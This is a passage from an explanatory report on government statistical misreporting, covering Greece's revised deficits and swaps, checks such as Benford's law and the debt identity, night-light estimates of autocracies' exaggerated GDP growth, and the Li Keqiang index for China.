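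According to DW's *Greece Admits Breaking Rules* (2004), the new finance minister, Giorgos Alogoskoufis, said in November 2004 that the deficit had not been below 3 percent in any year since 1999. For 1999, the year that mattered most for euro entry, whether this is true depends on how military equipment is counted. Eurostat counted equipment when Greece paid for it, because nobody had data on deliveries. Without that correction, the revised deficit for 1999 would be 2.6 percent rather than 3.4. If much of the equipment paid for in 1999 arrived later, Greece may have met the 3 percent limit that year, though its deficit was still higher than the 1.8 percent it had reported. Commission officials said that Greece's euro membership was not in question.

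The choice of method also suited the new government. Counting payments and counting deliveries give the same total over many years, but counting payments assigned more of the spending to the previous government's years in office. This doesn't make the revision wrong, since the spending was real and Greece had no delivery data to use instead.

### Two deficits for the same year

In April 2009 Greece reported a deficit of 5.0 percent of GDP for 2008. On 2 October, two days before an election, it reported 5.6 percent. The Socialists won, and on 21 October Greece replaced the figure with 7.7 percent. It also raised the planned deficit for 2009 from 3.7 to 12.5 percent.

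The change to the 2009 figure was larger and better known, but it is weaker evidence of false reporting. The 3.7 percent figure was a plan, and by October a recession and overspending in an election year had made it unattainable. Accounting decisions also added to the increase. The Commission therefore examined only the figures for past years. It broke the €6.3 billion increase in the 2008 deficit into the parts below and provisionally judged most of them.

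| Item | Added to the 2008 deficit (€ million) | Commission's view in January 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid hospital bills | 2,600 | The €2.5 billion added on 21 October was wrongly recorded |
| State budget balance | 710 | Major doubts about the revision |
| Tax revenue | 650 | Probably an error in estimation |
| Social security and local government | 600 | Greek explanation insufficient |
| Accrued interest | 450 | Deliberate misreporting |
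| Abolished accounts | 300 | Deliberate misreporting |
| DEKA, a state holding company | 230 | Probably an error |
| Loan guarantees | 218 | Unwillingness to follow the rules |
| Swap write-offs | 210 | Deliberate misreporting |
| Treasury accounts | 192 | Amount still to be checked |
| EU grants | 30 | Deliberate misreporting on 2 October, since reversed |
| Other | 122 | No verdict |
| **Total** | **6,312** | |

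The case for deliberate misreporting is strongest for interest, swaps and abolished accounts. In March 2009, the accounting office's debt division calculated that the interest adjustment should be €495 million, but its superiors sent the statistical service a figure of €45 million. The missing digit could be a typing error, but the swap figure is harder to explain that way. When Greece cancelled some swaps (contracts to exchange future payments) in 2008, it received €210 million that EU rules didn't count as revenue. Someone in the accounting office entered the correction in the table, then cancelled it with an equal amount of the opposite sign. Another €300 million came from closing government accounts and counting the money in them as new revenue. The accounting office knew by April that this needed correcting and didn't tell the statistical service.

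When Eurostat asked what had happened, the accounting office replied that it had sent correct figures and couldn't say how the wrong ones got into the tables. The statistical service then provided emails from March 2009 in which the accounting office had sent the wrong figures.

The statistical service had altered figures too. On 2 October it changed the adjustment for EU grants, which lowered the deficit figure by €186 million, and said it had new information on Greece's grant claims. The office that handled those claims said its figures hadn't changed since April. For 2006 to 2008, the service reported about €1 billion less in unpaid hospital bills than its own survey had found. It told Eurostat that it had distrusted the survey's financial answers, but also that its national accounts division had not made the decision to report the lower amount.

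The three items labelled deliberate (interest, abolished accounts and swaps) add up to €960 million, or 15 percent of the revision. The hospital bills omitted for 2008 add another €618 million. Correcting only these four items would have raised the 2008 deficit from about 5 percent of GDP to a little under 6. The remaining increase came from errors, disputed decisions and items the Commission hadn't resolved, so only part of the revision from 5.0 to 7.7 percent can be called deliberate misreporting.

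### The hospital bills

The biggest item suggests manipulation in the opposite direction. For years, Greek public hospitals had run up bills with drug and equipment suppliers. On 21 October the finance ministry instructed the statistical service to add €2.5 billion of these bills to the 2008 deficit.

The service objected to the ministry that the amount was unreliable, and nobody knew the true total. The bills came from several years, so there was no reason to count them all in 2008. A law of May 2009 had allowed the state to pay them but named no amount, and the payments were due in 2010. In a similar case in 2005, Greece had spread the bills over the years in which hospitals incurred them.

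The head of the statistical service contacted Eurostat repeatedly between 16 and 21 October to complain of political interference. By his account, the accounting office first sent him figures that put the 2008 deficit at 6.7 percent of GDP. He was then told to wait until the office had met the minister, and finally to send new figures, which put the deficit at 7.7 percent, whatever his objections. The hospital item was worth 1.05 percent of GDP, so it could explain almost all of the difference.

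A new government benefits from a bad figure for its predecessor's last year. Voters blame the previous government, and old bills recorded in that year don't add to later deficits. Any improvement afterwards also looks larger, as it did for the new leaders in Liaoning and Inner Mongolia.

The new government's estimates also changed the quarterly figures. On 27 October the statistical service raised its deficit figure for the first quarter of 2009 from €2.7 billion to €7.5 billion, and for the second from €3.5 billion to €12.4 billion. It had divided up the ministry's forecast for the whole year rather than using new data for those quarters.

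Still, the new government's deficit figure for 2008 was too low. In November 2010, Eurostat validated a 2008 deficit of 9.4 percent of GDP. The ministry was wrong to order the hospital entry without evidence, even though the resulting total was closer to the validated figure than the earlier total had been.

### How the 2009 deficit reached 15.4 percent

Estimates of Greece's 2009 deficit kept rising after the year ended. The Council used an estimate of 12¾ percent of GDP in February 2010, and Greece reported 13.6 percent in April. In May the other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund agreed to lend Greece €110 billion because it could no longer borrow at affordable rates. In November the deficit figure rose to 15.4 percent, with debt at 126.8 percent of GDP. Agence Europe's *First “reliable” Greek statistics in five years* (2010) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying this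 was the first time in five or six years that Greek figures had come without a "yes, but".

Part of the last increase came from moving loss-making state companies, such as the railways, into the government accounts, where their losses counted towards the deficit. EU rules required this because the companies covered too little of their costs from sales. A new, independent statistical authority compiled the figures, and Eurostat checked them under auditing powers it had gained that summer. Greece later prosecuted the authority's head, Andreas Georgiou, over the 2009 deficit figure, which has remained above 15 percent after further revisions.

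### The 2001 currency swaps

Greece's best-known accounting trick used currency swaps, and it probably broke no statistical rule when Greece first used it. A currency swap exchanges payments in one currency for payments in another, and governments often use swaps to protect themselves against changes in exchange rates. Suppose a government owes $1,000 when a dollar is worth €1.10, so its debt is €1,100. It then signs a swap with a bank at a rate of only €1.00 per dollar. EU rules valued such debt at the exchange rate in the swap contract, so the reported debt falls to €1,000.

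The bank has in effect lent the government the €100 it gave up, which it recovers with interest through larger payments from the government in later years. But the EU definition of public debt excluded derivatives such as swaps, so the loan didn't appear in the government's reported debt. Economists call such a contract an off-market swap because its exchange rate differs from the market rate.

Goldman Sachs, which arranged the Greek swaps, said in 2010 that the swaps had lowered Greece's reported debt by about €2.4 billion, from 105.3 to 103.7 percent of GDP. Greece signed the main contracts in 2001, after EU leaders had approved its entry to the euro, so the common claim that these swaps got it in is wrong.

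The swaps were bent behaviour rather than manipulation as this report uses the term, because the lower debt figure followed from a real contract and the existing rules.

Greece's later answers about the swaps are harder to defend. In March 2008 Eurostat published guidance on how to record derivatives. During a visit that September, it asked why Greece's swap adjustments were the largest in Europe relative to GDP. The accounting office answered that the state generally didn't use non-standard swaps and the few it had were very small. When Eurostat asked again in February 2010, Greece declared an off-market swap from 2001 for the first time, according to American Banker's *Eurostat Wants More Access to EU Gov't Accounts*. The debt figures published that November included about €5 billion for the swaps. *Eurostat chief says Greek swaps deals legal* (2011) reports that a few months later Eurostat's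 head, Walter Radermacher, told a Greek newspaper there was "absolutely no problem" with the swaps.

### What outsiders could have seen

Nobody outside the finance ministry could have known that an official had turned 495 into 45. But some evidence that the deficits were too low was public, and the simplest check uses figures that Greece itself published:

change in debt = deficit + other adjustments

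Statisticians call the last term the stock-flow adjustment. It includes borrowing to buy financial assets and changes in the value of foreign debt when exchange rates move. In a country with honest figures, the adjustment should usually be small and roughly cancel out over the years.

Before the 2004 revision, Greek figures showed debt rising from €111.9 billion in 1998 to €118.6 billion in 1999, an increase of €6.7 billion. The reported deficit was only €2.0 billion, which left €4.7 billion of the increase, or 4.1 percent of GDP, unexplained by the deficit. In 1998 the gap was €4.1 billion, or 3.9 percent of GDP. Gaps larger than the reported deficit in two consecutive years were a good reason to question the figures.

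However, the check couldn't show how much of the gap came from misreporting. Eurostat's corrections raised the 1999 deficit to €3.9 billion, but they also raised the growth of debt to €7.7 billion. This removed less than a fifth of the gap and left €3.8 billion unexplained. Some of the rest may have had innocent causes, such as a fall in the drachma that made foreign debt more expensive.

The same check would have raised questions about the 2008 deficit. The ratios Greece reported in October 2009 imply that its debt grew by roughly €20 billion during 2008, but in April it had reported a deficit of €12.2 billion. The check misses unpaid hospital bills, however, because the EU doesn't count them as debt. A government that hides them lowers its reported deficit without creating a gap between the deficit and the growth in debt, at least until it borrows to pay them.

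The Council used the identity in its 2010 decision because it expected reliable Greek deficit figures to take time. It capped the 2010 deficit at €21.27 billion and that year's increase in debt at €21.76 billion. Greece could no longer meet its target just by leaving an expense out of the deficit, because borrowing to pay for that expense would break the debt limit.

Outsiders could also see that Greece kept revising its deficits upward. Greece first put its 2004 deficit at 6.1 percent of GDP and later at 7.5. The figure for 2005 rose from 4.5 to 5.2, for 2006 from 2.6 to 2.9, and for 2007 from 2.8 to 3.7. The ratios rose even though Greece had raised its GDP estimates by about a tenth in 2007, which alone would have lowered them. Lenders could see these revisions, but until 2008 they charged Greece only slightly more interest than Germany.

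A third check looks for odd patterns in the digits. In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, the first digit is 1 about 30 percent of the time and 9 less than 5 percent. Benford's law gives the expected share of each first digit *d* as

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Under Benford's law, numbers in many data sets start with 1 more often than with any other digit. A budget that grows at a steady rate shows why. It has to double to go from 100 million to 200 million, so it spends a long time starting with 1. It needs to grow only 11 percent to go from 900 million to a billion, so it spends much less time starting with 9. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly, so auditors use the law to decide which accounts to examine more closely.

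Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2011), in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data*, applied the test to deficit-related data that EU members had reported to Eurostat. For each country they compared the number of times each first digit appeared with the number Benford's law predicts, using

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

A larger value means a worse fit. Greece had the largest average deviation of the euro countries. This fits what investigators had found, but the paper came out after the scandal, so the result was not a prediction.

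The test also raises false alarms. With nine possible digits, unmanipulated data that follows Benford's law will exceed a χ² of 15.5 about 5 percent of the time. If all 27 countries then in the EU had reported honestly and each had been tested once, the chance of at least one failure would have been about 75 percent. Unmanipulated data can also depart from the law because the numbers cover a narrow range or because a rule makes certain amounts common. Belgium's data deviated the most among the euro countries after Greece's, and no similar scandal followed there.

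The test can also miss real falsification. Changing the interest adjustment from 495 to 45 and the EU grants figure from 1,636 to 1,450 left both first digits the same. Greek officials altered a few entries in large tables rather than inventing whole columns, so there was little for a digit test to detect. The test might help Eurostat choose which country to visit first, but the debt identity gave a stronger warning and an amount to ask about.

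### Why Eurostat's visits didn't stop it

Eurostat suspected the Greek figures for years. Between 2004 and the end of 2009 it made ten visits to check them and published five reservations, which are public warnings that it doubted a country's data. No other member state received as much attention. In 2008, for instance, the visits led Greece to raise its reported deficit for 2007 from 2.8 to 3.5 percent of GDP, which put it back over the limit.

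But Eurostat had no power to audit. After the 2004 revisions, the Commission proposed regular in-depth visits to every member state and a general duty to give Eurostat the information it asked for. The Council, made up of the governments whose figures Eurostat was supposed to check, agreed to less. Visits for checking methods would be exceptional, had to stay within "the purely statistical domain", and would deal mainly with the officials who reported the figures.

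As a result, Eurostat mostly saw tables that the accounting office had already altered. It could ask whether Greece was using the right method for interest, but the debt division had used the right method and its superiors changed the correct amount afterwards. The Commission admitted that the system assumed good faith and that "Deliberate misreporting or fraud is not foreseen in the regulation."

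Much of the work after 2004 went into fixing methods. Greece and Eurostat agreed on a plan with better questionnaires and more consistency checks, and Greece carried out most of it. The Commission also began legal proceedings over the 2004 findings, but closed them in 2007 after Greece dealt with the specific complaints. The Commission later concluded that even full compliance with the plan would not have prevented the deliberate misreporting of 2009.

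The Commission had an interest in blaming Eurostat's limited powers rather than its judgement, since Eurostat is part of the Commission. The Commission's own review in December 2004 had also found shortcomings in Eurostat's work, according to a summary of a press release by the European Commission (2004). Eurostat had at one point let Greece treat half of its payments to state companies as share purchases, apparently without a written record of the decision. In April 2009, Eurostat approved the 5.0 percent deficit figure for 2008, which the Commission later conceded was a mistake.

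More suspicion would not have been enough, because Eurostat had no right to inspect the hospitals' accounts. That spring it had doubts about the hospital bills and asked Greece to certify that it had reported them in full. The health ministry sent two signed letters confirming that the amounts were those the government recognised, although the statistical service's survey already showed about €1 billion more.

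## Using night lights to estimate overstated growth

Places usually get brighter at night as people there produce and consume more, and satellites can photograph this light without help from a country's government. Eurostat, by contrast, had to check Greece's figures with documents that Greek officials supplied. Economists first used night lights to improve growth estimates for countries with poor statistics, and later to test whether dictatorships exaggerate growth more than democracies do.

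### What the satellites record

The longest record of the earth's night lights comes from the US Air Force's Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP). The Air Force designed the satellites' sensors to find clouds by moonlight, but they also detect the lights of towns. The digital archive begins in 1992.

*Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) describes how US government scientists turn satellite images of the Earth at night into annual data. They discard observations affected by bright moonlight, late sunsets in summer, northern lights, forest fires or cloud, which leaves about 39 usable nights a year for an average spot. They then average those nights and give each cell of less than a square kilometre a brightness value from 0 (dark) to 63.

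This scale loses information at both ends. Every city centre brighter than the maximum is recorded as 63, so the data don't show further growth there. This affects 0.1 percent of cells worldwide but 1.6 percent in the Netherlands. At the dim end, the processing removes many faint lights along with the noise, and more than 99 percent of Madagascar and Mozambique is recorded as dark.

The sensors' sensitivity also changed over time, and nobody recorded the settings, so a reading of 20 in 1995 may represent a different amount of light from a reading of 20 in 2005. Researchers therefore compare countries within the same year. If a new satellite makes the whole world look 10 percent brighter, they look for countries that brightened by more or less than 10 percent.

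A newer sensor, the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS), has supplied data since 2012. It measures light on a calibrated scale and is more accurate than the DMSP satellites used in the older studies. But it passes over at about 1:30 a.m., when most shops and restaurants have closed, while the DMSP satellites passed over between 8:30 and 10 p.m.

The main studies of exaggerated GDP rely on DMSP, the older sensor, and the choice of sensor can change a result considerably. When Gibson, Jiang and Zhang estimated how expected typhoon damage affected economic activity in Philippine municipalities, the effect looked over 50 percent larger with DMSP data than with VIIRS data (*Are disaster impact estimates distorted by errors in popular night-time lights data?*). Zhang, Gibson and Deng found that DMSP data understate inequality between places in the United States and China. *Illuminating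 the Global South* adjusts the two records to reduce such errors and joins them into one series for 1992 to 2023, which it tests mainly in Africa and other low-income regions.

Light at night tracks economic activity because people need it for almost anything they do in the evening, and they use more of it as they get richer. South Korea's GDP grew by 119 percent from 1992 to 2008 and its average light reading rose by 72 percent, while North Korea's reading fell by 7 percent. Satellites recorded no light at Ilakaka, Madagascar, until people found sapphires nearby in late 1998, and a lit town appeared in the data over the next five years.

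The link between light and GDP is weaker in the short run and depends on what is growing. Indonesia's GDP fell 13 percent in the crisis of 1998, but its light fell only 6 percent. A new steelworks adds more light than a software company that produces the same value. Gas flares at oil fields are very bright, and Henderson and colleagues left out Equatorial Guinea because flares produced nearly all its light. Electricity use predicted GDP about as well as light did, but they had electricity data for only 61 percent of their observations.

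Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, found that in US counties from 2012 to 2019, a 1 percent increase in lit area went with 0.27 percent more GDP, while a 1 percent increase in the brightness of places already lit went with only 0.03 percent more. So satellites mostly detect new suburbs and building sites rather than more evening activity in places already lit. In an earlier experiment, researchers trying to make dark wilderness visible to the DMSP satellites needed a bank of 1,000-watt lamps with reflectors, and the satellites still missed the lamps on half the nights.

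### Combining light with official figures

Light is a poor measure of growth, but so are the national accounts of many poor countries. Henderson and colleagues treat the two as separate noisy readings of the same thing. Let *y* be a country's true growth, *z* the growth it reports and *x* the growth of its light:

*z* = *y* + error in the accounts

*x* = β*y* + error in the light

Here β is the elasticity of light with respect to true GDP. The key assumption is that the two errors are unrelated. Miscounting shops in the capital doesn't affect satellite readings, so when both measures show fast growth, growth was probably fast.

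To predict GDP growth from light, they compared the two across countries and found an elasticity of about 0.3. Ten percent more light goes with about 3 percent more GDP. This doesn't mean that light grows three times as fast as the economy. Their preferred estimate of β is 1.15, so light grows only slightly faster than GDP. The predictive elasticity is lower because light is noisy:

predictive elasticity = (1/β) × β²σ*ᵧ*² / (β²σ*ᵧ*² + σ*ₓ*²)

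Here σ*ᵧ*² is the variance of true growth and σ*ₓ*² is the variance of the error in light. With their estimates of 0.054 and 0.128, true growth accounts for about 36 percent of the variation in light growth. Dividing 0.36 by 1.15 gives 0.31. When a country's light rises by 10 percent, much of the rise is probably noise.

They then take a weighted average of reported growth and the growth that light predicts. The most accurate average gives each reading a weight that depends on the other's error:

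weight on official growth = error variance of light estimate / (error variance of light estimate + error variance of official growth)

The World Bank gave 30 of the countries in the study very low marks for their statistics. For these countries, the error variance over 13 years is about 0.035 for the light estimate and 0.037 for the official figure, which correspond to typical errors of roughly 1.4 and 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Because the two are about equally inaccurate, they get nearly equal weights, 0.48 for official growth and 0.52 for light. Among 83 low- and middle-income countries with better statistics, the official error variance is only 0.006, so official growth gets a weight of 0.85.

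Myanmar is the most striking case. Its official growth from 1992–93 to 2005–06 averaged 10.02 percent a year. The equation that predicts total growth over those 13 years, in logarithms, is

predicted growth = 0.365 + 0.327 × growth of light

The published results imply that Myanmar's night light grew by only about 17 percent over the whole period, or 0.159 in logarithms. From this, the equation gives economic growth of 0.417 in logarithms, or 3.26 percent a year. Averaging this with the official figure in logarithms gives 6.48 percent a year. The table shows annual percentage growth for Myanmar and some of the other 29 countries.

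| Country | Official | Predicted from light | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 10.02 | 3.26 | 6.48 |
| Angola | 6.99 | 3.88 | 5.37 |
| Vietnam | 7.60 | 5.80 | 6.67 |
| Liberia | 6.75 | 7.03 | 6.89 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 1.82 | 4.91 | 3.40 |
| Burundi | −0.71 | 2.89 | 1.13 |

Burundi's predicted growth is barely above the 2.8 percent or so a year that the equation gives a country whose light didn't change at all. That baseline comes from the constant in the equation, 0.365, which reflects how much GDP typically grew in these countries, along with any change in the sensors. Burundi's light therefore hardly grew. Its estimate is higher than its very low official figure because the method moved that figure towards the average, not because the satellites revealed a hidden boom.

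The equal weights also depend on an assumption. The data aren't enough to separate real variation from error, so Henderson and colleagues assumed that 90 percent of the variation in reported growth among the countries with better statistics was real. The official figures of the 30 countries with the worst statistics would have got a weight of 0.56 if they had assumed 100 percent, and 0.26 if they had assumed 60 percent. They note that a parallel study by Chen and Nordhaus gave light a smaller weight.

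Gibson and colleagues object that the original paper may make light look more informative than it is. Its main result explains 77 percent of the variation in GDP within countries, but most of that comes from allowing for the year, and the share falls to 21 percent without it. The original paper also reports the lower number, though less prominently. Light can improve a growth estimate for a country with bad statistics, but a discrepancy of a point or two in one country is weak evidence.

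### A test for exaggeration

The model treats errors in official growth as random, but a government that lies about growth will usually misstate it in the same direction. Henderson and colleagues thought Myanmar's regime "would not be averse to exaggerating GDP growth", but they didn't pursue the suspicion. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, tested for exaggeration by comparing autocracies with democracies. If the same growth in light goes with higher reported GDP growth in autocracies, they may be overstating their growth.

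The sample covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. It measures autocracy with the Freedom in the World index, in which the American organisation Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties. With *F* as a country's score, where higher means less free, the regression is

ln(GDP) = country effect + year effect + *a* ln(light) + *bF* + *cF*² + *d* [ln(light) × *F*]

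The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as a habit of leaving street lamps on. The year effect removes anything that affects every country at once, such as a new satellite. The terms with *b* and *c* let less free countries have a higher or lower GDP for the same amount of light, whatever the reason. The coefficient *d* measures how much the elasticity rises with each step away from freedom.

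The published value of *d* is 0.022. *Martinez (2022)*, an automated rerun that translated the original code into another programming language, got 0.0216. Suppose that in the freest countries, 10 percent more light goes with 3 percent more reported GDP, an elasticity of 0.30. In a country five steps less free, the elasticity is 0.30 + 5 × 0.022 = 0.41, so 10 percent more light goes with 4.1 percent more reported GDP. If light tracks true growth equally well in both places, the less free country has exaggerated its growth by a little over a third.

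Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. This is a share of the true growth rate, so

true growth = reported growth / 1.35

and an autocracy that reports 5 percent has really grown by about 3.7 percent. The difference compounds. At 5 percent a year an economy is 2.65 times as large after 20 years, and at 3.7 percent it is 2.07 times as large.

The formula describes the average pattern in countries that were mostly growing, and it can't be right in every year. If an autocracy's economy shrank by 2 percent, the formula would predict a reported fall of 2.7 percent, but a government trying to look better wouldn't exaggerate a decline.

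The size of the estimate has also changed between versions of the paper, though its direction has been steadier. An earlier version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2018), covered 179 countries up to 2008 and found that the most autocratic regimes inflated growth by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. Under that estimate, reported growth of 5 percent would mean true growth of about 3.8 to 4.3 percent.

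### When and where the excess appears

A higher elasticity in autocracies could have many causes. More persuasive evidence of overstated growth comes from when the excess appears and in which parts of GDP. Martinez found that it was larger in years when night lights suggested low growth and in the year before an election, both times when a government has more to gain from a good figure.

Foreign aid provides a better test because it can reverse the incentive. The International Development Association, part of the World Bank, gives grants and low-interest loans to countries whose income per person is below a threshold, so a government just under it has a reason not to look richer. Among countries that were eligible at first, the excess in autocracies' reported growth appeared only after they had crossed the threshold and no longer had aid to lose. Countries also change in other ways as they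 get richer, but it isn't obvious why those changes would affect night lights differently in autocracies and democracies, or why the difference would appear at that point.

The excess was also larger in countries without an elected legislature or executive and in countries without a constitutional court. It was absent among countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's standard for publishing data, which governments adopt when they want to borrow on international markets. Later revisions of GDP data did not remove the excess.

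The exaggeration also seems to be in the parts of GDP that nobody else records. Martinez found the excess in investment and government spending but not in private consumption, exports or imports. Household surveys provide some check on consumption, and trading partners record their own side of imports and exports. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022), Martinez said that governments avoid inflating the parts that third parties can verify. Chinese provinces followed much the same pattern, inflating investment heavily and consumption hardly at all.

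This last pattern could also arise without manipulation. Autocracies may really build more dams and motorways for each additional street lamp, which would make their investment grow quickly relative to their light. Martinez allowed for changes in the composition of GDP and still found the excess. But the composition data come from the same governments, so if they inflate investment, its share of GDP is wrong too.

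### Could honest figures produce the same gap?

The test works only if light responds to true growth in the same way in autocracies and democracies, apart from differences the regression allows for. It might not, for several reasons.

A change in economic structure, such as a shift from steel to software, can look like exaggeration in light data, just as it can in electricity data. Night lights also barely register agriculture. Gibson and colleagues cite earlier work in which the elasticity for farm output was a tenth of that for urban activity. Martinez found that changes in sector shares did not explain the excess.

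Urbanisation is harder to dismiss. In China, GDP moves much more with light in metropolitan counties than in other counties, and Gibson and colleagues show with a simulation that combining the two can more than double the measured elasticity. In the United States, GDP moves slightly less with light in metropolitan counties than in others, so combining them lowers the elasticity. American light has also been declining while GDP grows. A comparison of these two countries would therefore find a higher elasticity in the autocracy even if both reported honestly. Martinez found that urbanisation rates, the concentration of light within a country and access to electricity did not account for the result across the whole sample. That is reassuring, but an urbanisation rate only crudely captures the process that Gibson and colleagues describe.

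Most rich countries are democracies. Henderson and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.32 for low- and middle-income countries and one about 0.14 lower for rich countries. The margin of error was too wide to be sure of the difference, but if it is real, income could explain some of the gap between autocracies and democracies. Martinez reports that neither initial income nor the quality of a country's statistical office explains the gap.

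Saturation should weaken the finding. When a bright city grows but its reading stays at 63, the country records GDP growth without more light, which raises its elasticity of GDP to light. This happens mainly in rich, densely populated countries, most of which are democracies. The result also held after a correction for saturated cells.

Because light is a noisy measure of growth, the predictive elasticity in Henderson and colleagues' formula depends on how much true growth varies. It can therefore differ between democracies and autocracies even if every country reports honestly. For example, if the variance of true growth is 0.054 among democracies and 0.09 among autocracies, and light is equally noisy in both, the formula gives elasticities of 0.31 and 0.42. The elasticity for autocracies is 35 percent higher.

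Exaggeration explains Martinez's results better than unequal variation in true growth does, even if such variation adds something to the 35 percent. Autocracies may well differ more among themselves than democracies do. *The Personalist Penalty* compares growth across regime types using eight GDP series and eight classifications of autocracies. Whenever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in those where one person or a small elite held power. But greater variation in true growth should also raise the elasticity of consumption and trade, and Martinez found no excess there. It also would not explain why the excess in the GDP elasticity appears after a country loses its aid.

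How countries' political systems are rated seems to matter least, since Martinez got similar results with a different rating, Polity IV. The least democratic countries account for most of the effect, so the estimate is weak evidence about countries in the middle of the scale.

The result doesn't depend on a handful of observations either. In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) asked how many of the 3,895 observations would have to be deleted to turn *d* negative. Martinez had already found a set of 136 that would do it, and a later method found a set of 110, or 2.8 percent. Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that no set of 0.7 percent or less would be enough. The 110 were chosen for their influence on the estimate, and deleting 110 at random would be very unlikely to turn *d* negative. But five countries observed for 22 years also supply 110 observations,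 so a few unusual countries might be able to overturn the result. Making *d* statistically insignificant would take fewer deletions than reversing its sign.

### From an average to a single country

The 35 percent figure is an average across autocracies, so some may report honestly while others report twice their actual growth. Martinez adjusts reported growth downward based on a country's freedom score, so two countries with the same score and the same reported growth get the same correction, even if one has never falsified anything.

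The corrections greatly change international rankings. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that five of the 20 fastest-growing economies from 1992 to 2013 were democracies in the official data, compared with ten in the adjusted data. In the earlier version, total growth in China and Myanmar falls from more than 1.2 in logarithms to slightly less than 0.9, which means their economies grew to about 2.4 times their original size instead of more than 3.3 times.

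If China reported growth of 8 percent, dividing by 1.35 gives 5.9 percent, about 2 points lower. Chen and colleagues used tax receipts and also took about 2 points a year off China's reported real growth, though only about 1 point held up well when they used other methods. Both approaches put growth below the reported rate. But the night-light deduction is based on the average for autocracies, so it would be the same even if China's own light had perfectly matched its reported growth.

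Estimating how much one country overstates its growth requires knowing how light and GDP are related in that country. Roger found that this relationship varies widely from place to place. In *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019) therefore used a separate elasticity for each of 132 countries, and they estimated much less exaggeration than Martinez did.

Smaller estimates were partly inevitable, because a method that gives each country its own elasticity can't detect exaggeration by a constant factor. Suppose a country truly grows by 4 percent in a typical year and always multiplies its growth by 1.35, so it reports 5.4 percent. Its reported GDP will rise unusually fast relative to its light every year, and the method will treat this as normal for that country. A method that uses a common elasticity would detect the exaggeration, but it would also wrongly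 flag an honest country whose growth happens to produce little light. Researchers can't distinguish these two countries using light alone. A country-specific method can still detect a change, such as a government starting to exaggerate before an election.

Chan and colleagues found that in democracies, when reported growth exceeded the growth predicted from night lights by 1 percent, the share of people intending to vote for the government later rose by about 0.5 percent. They found no such pattern in autocracies. They interpret this as evidence that governments gain support by overstating growth. The gap could also be real growth that satellites miss, such as a boom in services, since voters who benefit from it will like the government too. But if they are right, democracies also overstate growth, and the 35 percent figure measures only how much more autocracies do so.

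Applying an elasticity estimated across many countries to a single event is also risky. Gibson and colleagues discuss a study of India's sudden withdrawal of most banknotes in 2016, which reduced light by 12 percent. The study multiplied this by Henderson and colleagues' elasticity of 0.3 and concluded that output fell by 3.6 percent. But that elasticity came from annual, national data from the older sensor, while the Indian data were quarterly, district-level and from the newer one. Studies of changes over time in American and Chinese counties and states have usually found elasticities below 0.1. An elasticity of 0.1 would imply that India's output fell by 1.2 percent.

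Researchers have also used night lights to look for exaggeration within China and to decide how much weight to give China's other economic indicators. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) ranks Chinese cities by light and by reported GDP, then subtracts the GDP rank from the light rank. A city that ranks 40th in light and 25th in GDP scores 15, which may indicate over-reporting. Cities where social media accounts published articles with specific GDP data tended to exaggerate less by this measure. Ranking avoids assuming an exact elasticity between light and GDP. Comparing cities within one country removes many national differences, but not differences in what each city produces.

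Other researchers now use Martinez's adjusted GDP figures as data, which can make their arguments circular. Alvarez (2024) re-examined the link between economic freedom and income and found it 1.1 to 1.62 times as strong with adjusted GDP as with official GDP. Some of that increase comes from the adjustment itself, which lowers growth most for countries with little political freedom. These countries tend to have little economic freedom too, so the adjusted data would show a stronger link even if their official figures had been correct.

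## Electricity, freight and loans as checks on China's growth

Night lights are too noisy to show whether an economy has slowed in the past few months. Investors who want to know this about China watch figures published more often, and the best-known set comes from a Chinese politician.

### Li Keqiang's three figures

On 12 March 2007 Li Keqiang, then party secretary of Liaoning, told the US ambassador, Clark Randt, over dinner that GDP figures were "man-made" and therefore unreliable, according to the embassy's report, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*. Li instead watched electricity use, rail cargo and bank loans. Liaoning's electricity use had risen 10 percent in 2006, when the province reported GDP growth of 12.8 percent. Li considered the cargo and loan figures fairly accurate because the railway charged by weight and borrowers paid interest. He said with a smile that other statistics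 were "for reference only".

The reasons for trusting freight and loan figures are similar to those for trusting VAT receipts. For example, a station manager who invents 1,000 tonnes of cargo has to explain why the freight charges for it are missing.

WikiLeaks published the cable in late 2010, and The Economist soon combined the three figures into an index. Its first version swung between about −10 and 20 percent, according to Taniguchi (2015), in *克強指数はGDP統計よりも中国経済の実態を正確に反映するか*, a Japanese study of whether the index reflects China's economy better than GDP does. A common version, described in CME Group's *China's Li Keqiang Index* (2018), is

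index = 0.4 × loan growth + 0.4 × electricity growth + 0.2 × rail freight growth

Suppose loans grow by 14 percent, electricity use grows by 5 percent and freight falls by 2 percent. With weights of 40 percent on loans, 40 percent on electricity and 20 percent on freight, the index is 5.6 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 7.2. But Li never mentioned weights. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2017) defines the index as a simple average, which gives 5.7.

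Neither number is an estimate of GDP growth yet, because loans usually grow faster than the economy. Analysts therefore look at how official growth moved with the index in the past. If official growth was 10 percent when the index was 14, and 8 percent when it was 10, the relationship is

estimated growth = 3 + 0.5 × index

and an index of 7.2 means growth of 6.6 percent. This step has a cost. If officials had added two points to growth in both of those earlier years, the true relationship would start from 1 rather than 3, and true growth would now be 4.6 percent. An index scaled to official GDP can reveal that officials have started to exaggerate more, but it can't detect an exaggeration that was there all along.

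### Why the index drifts

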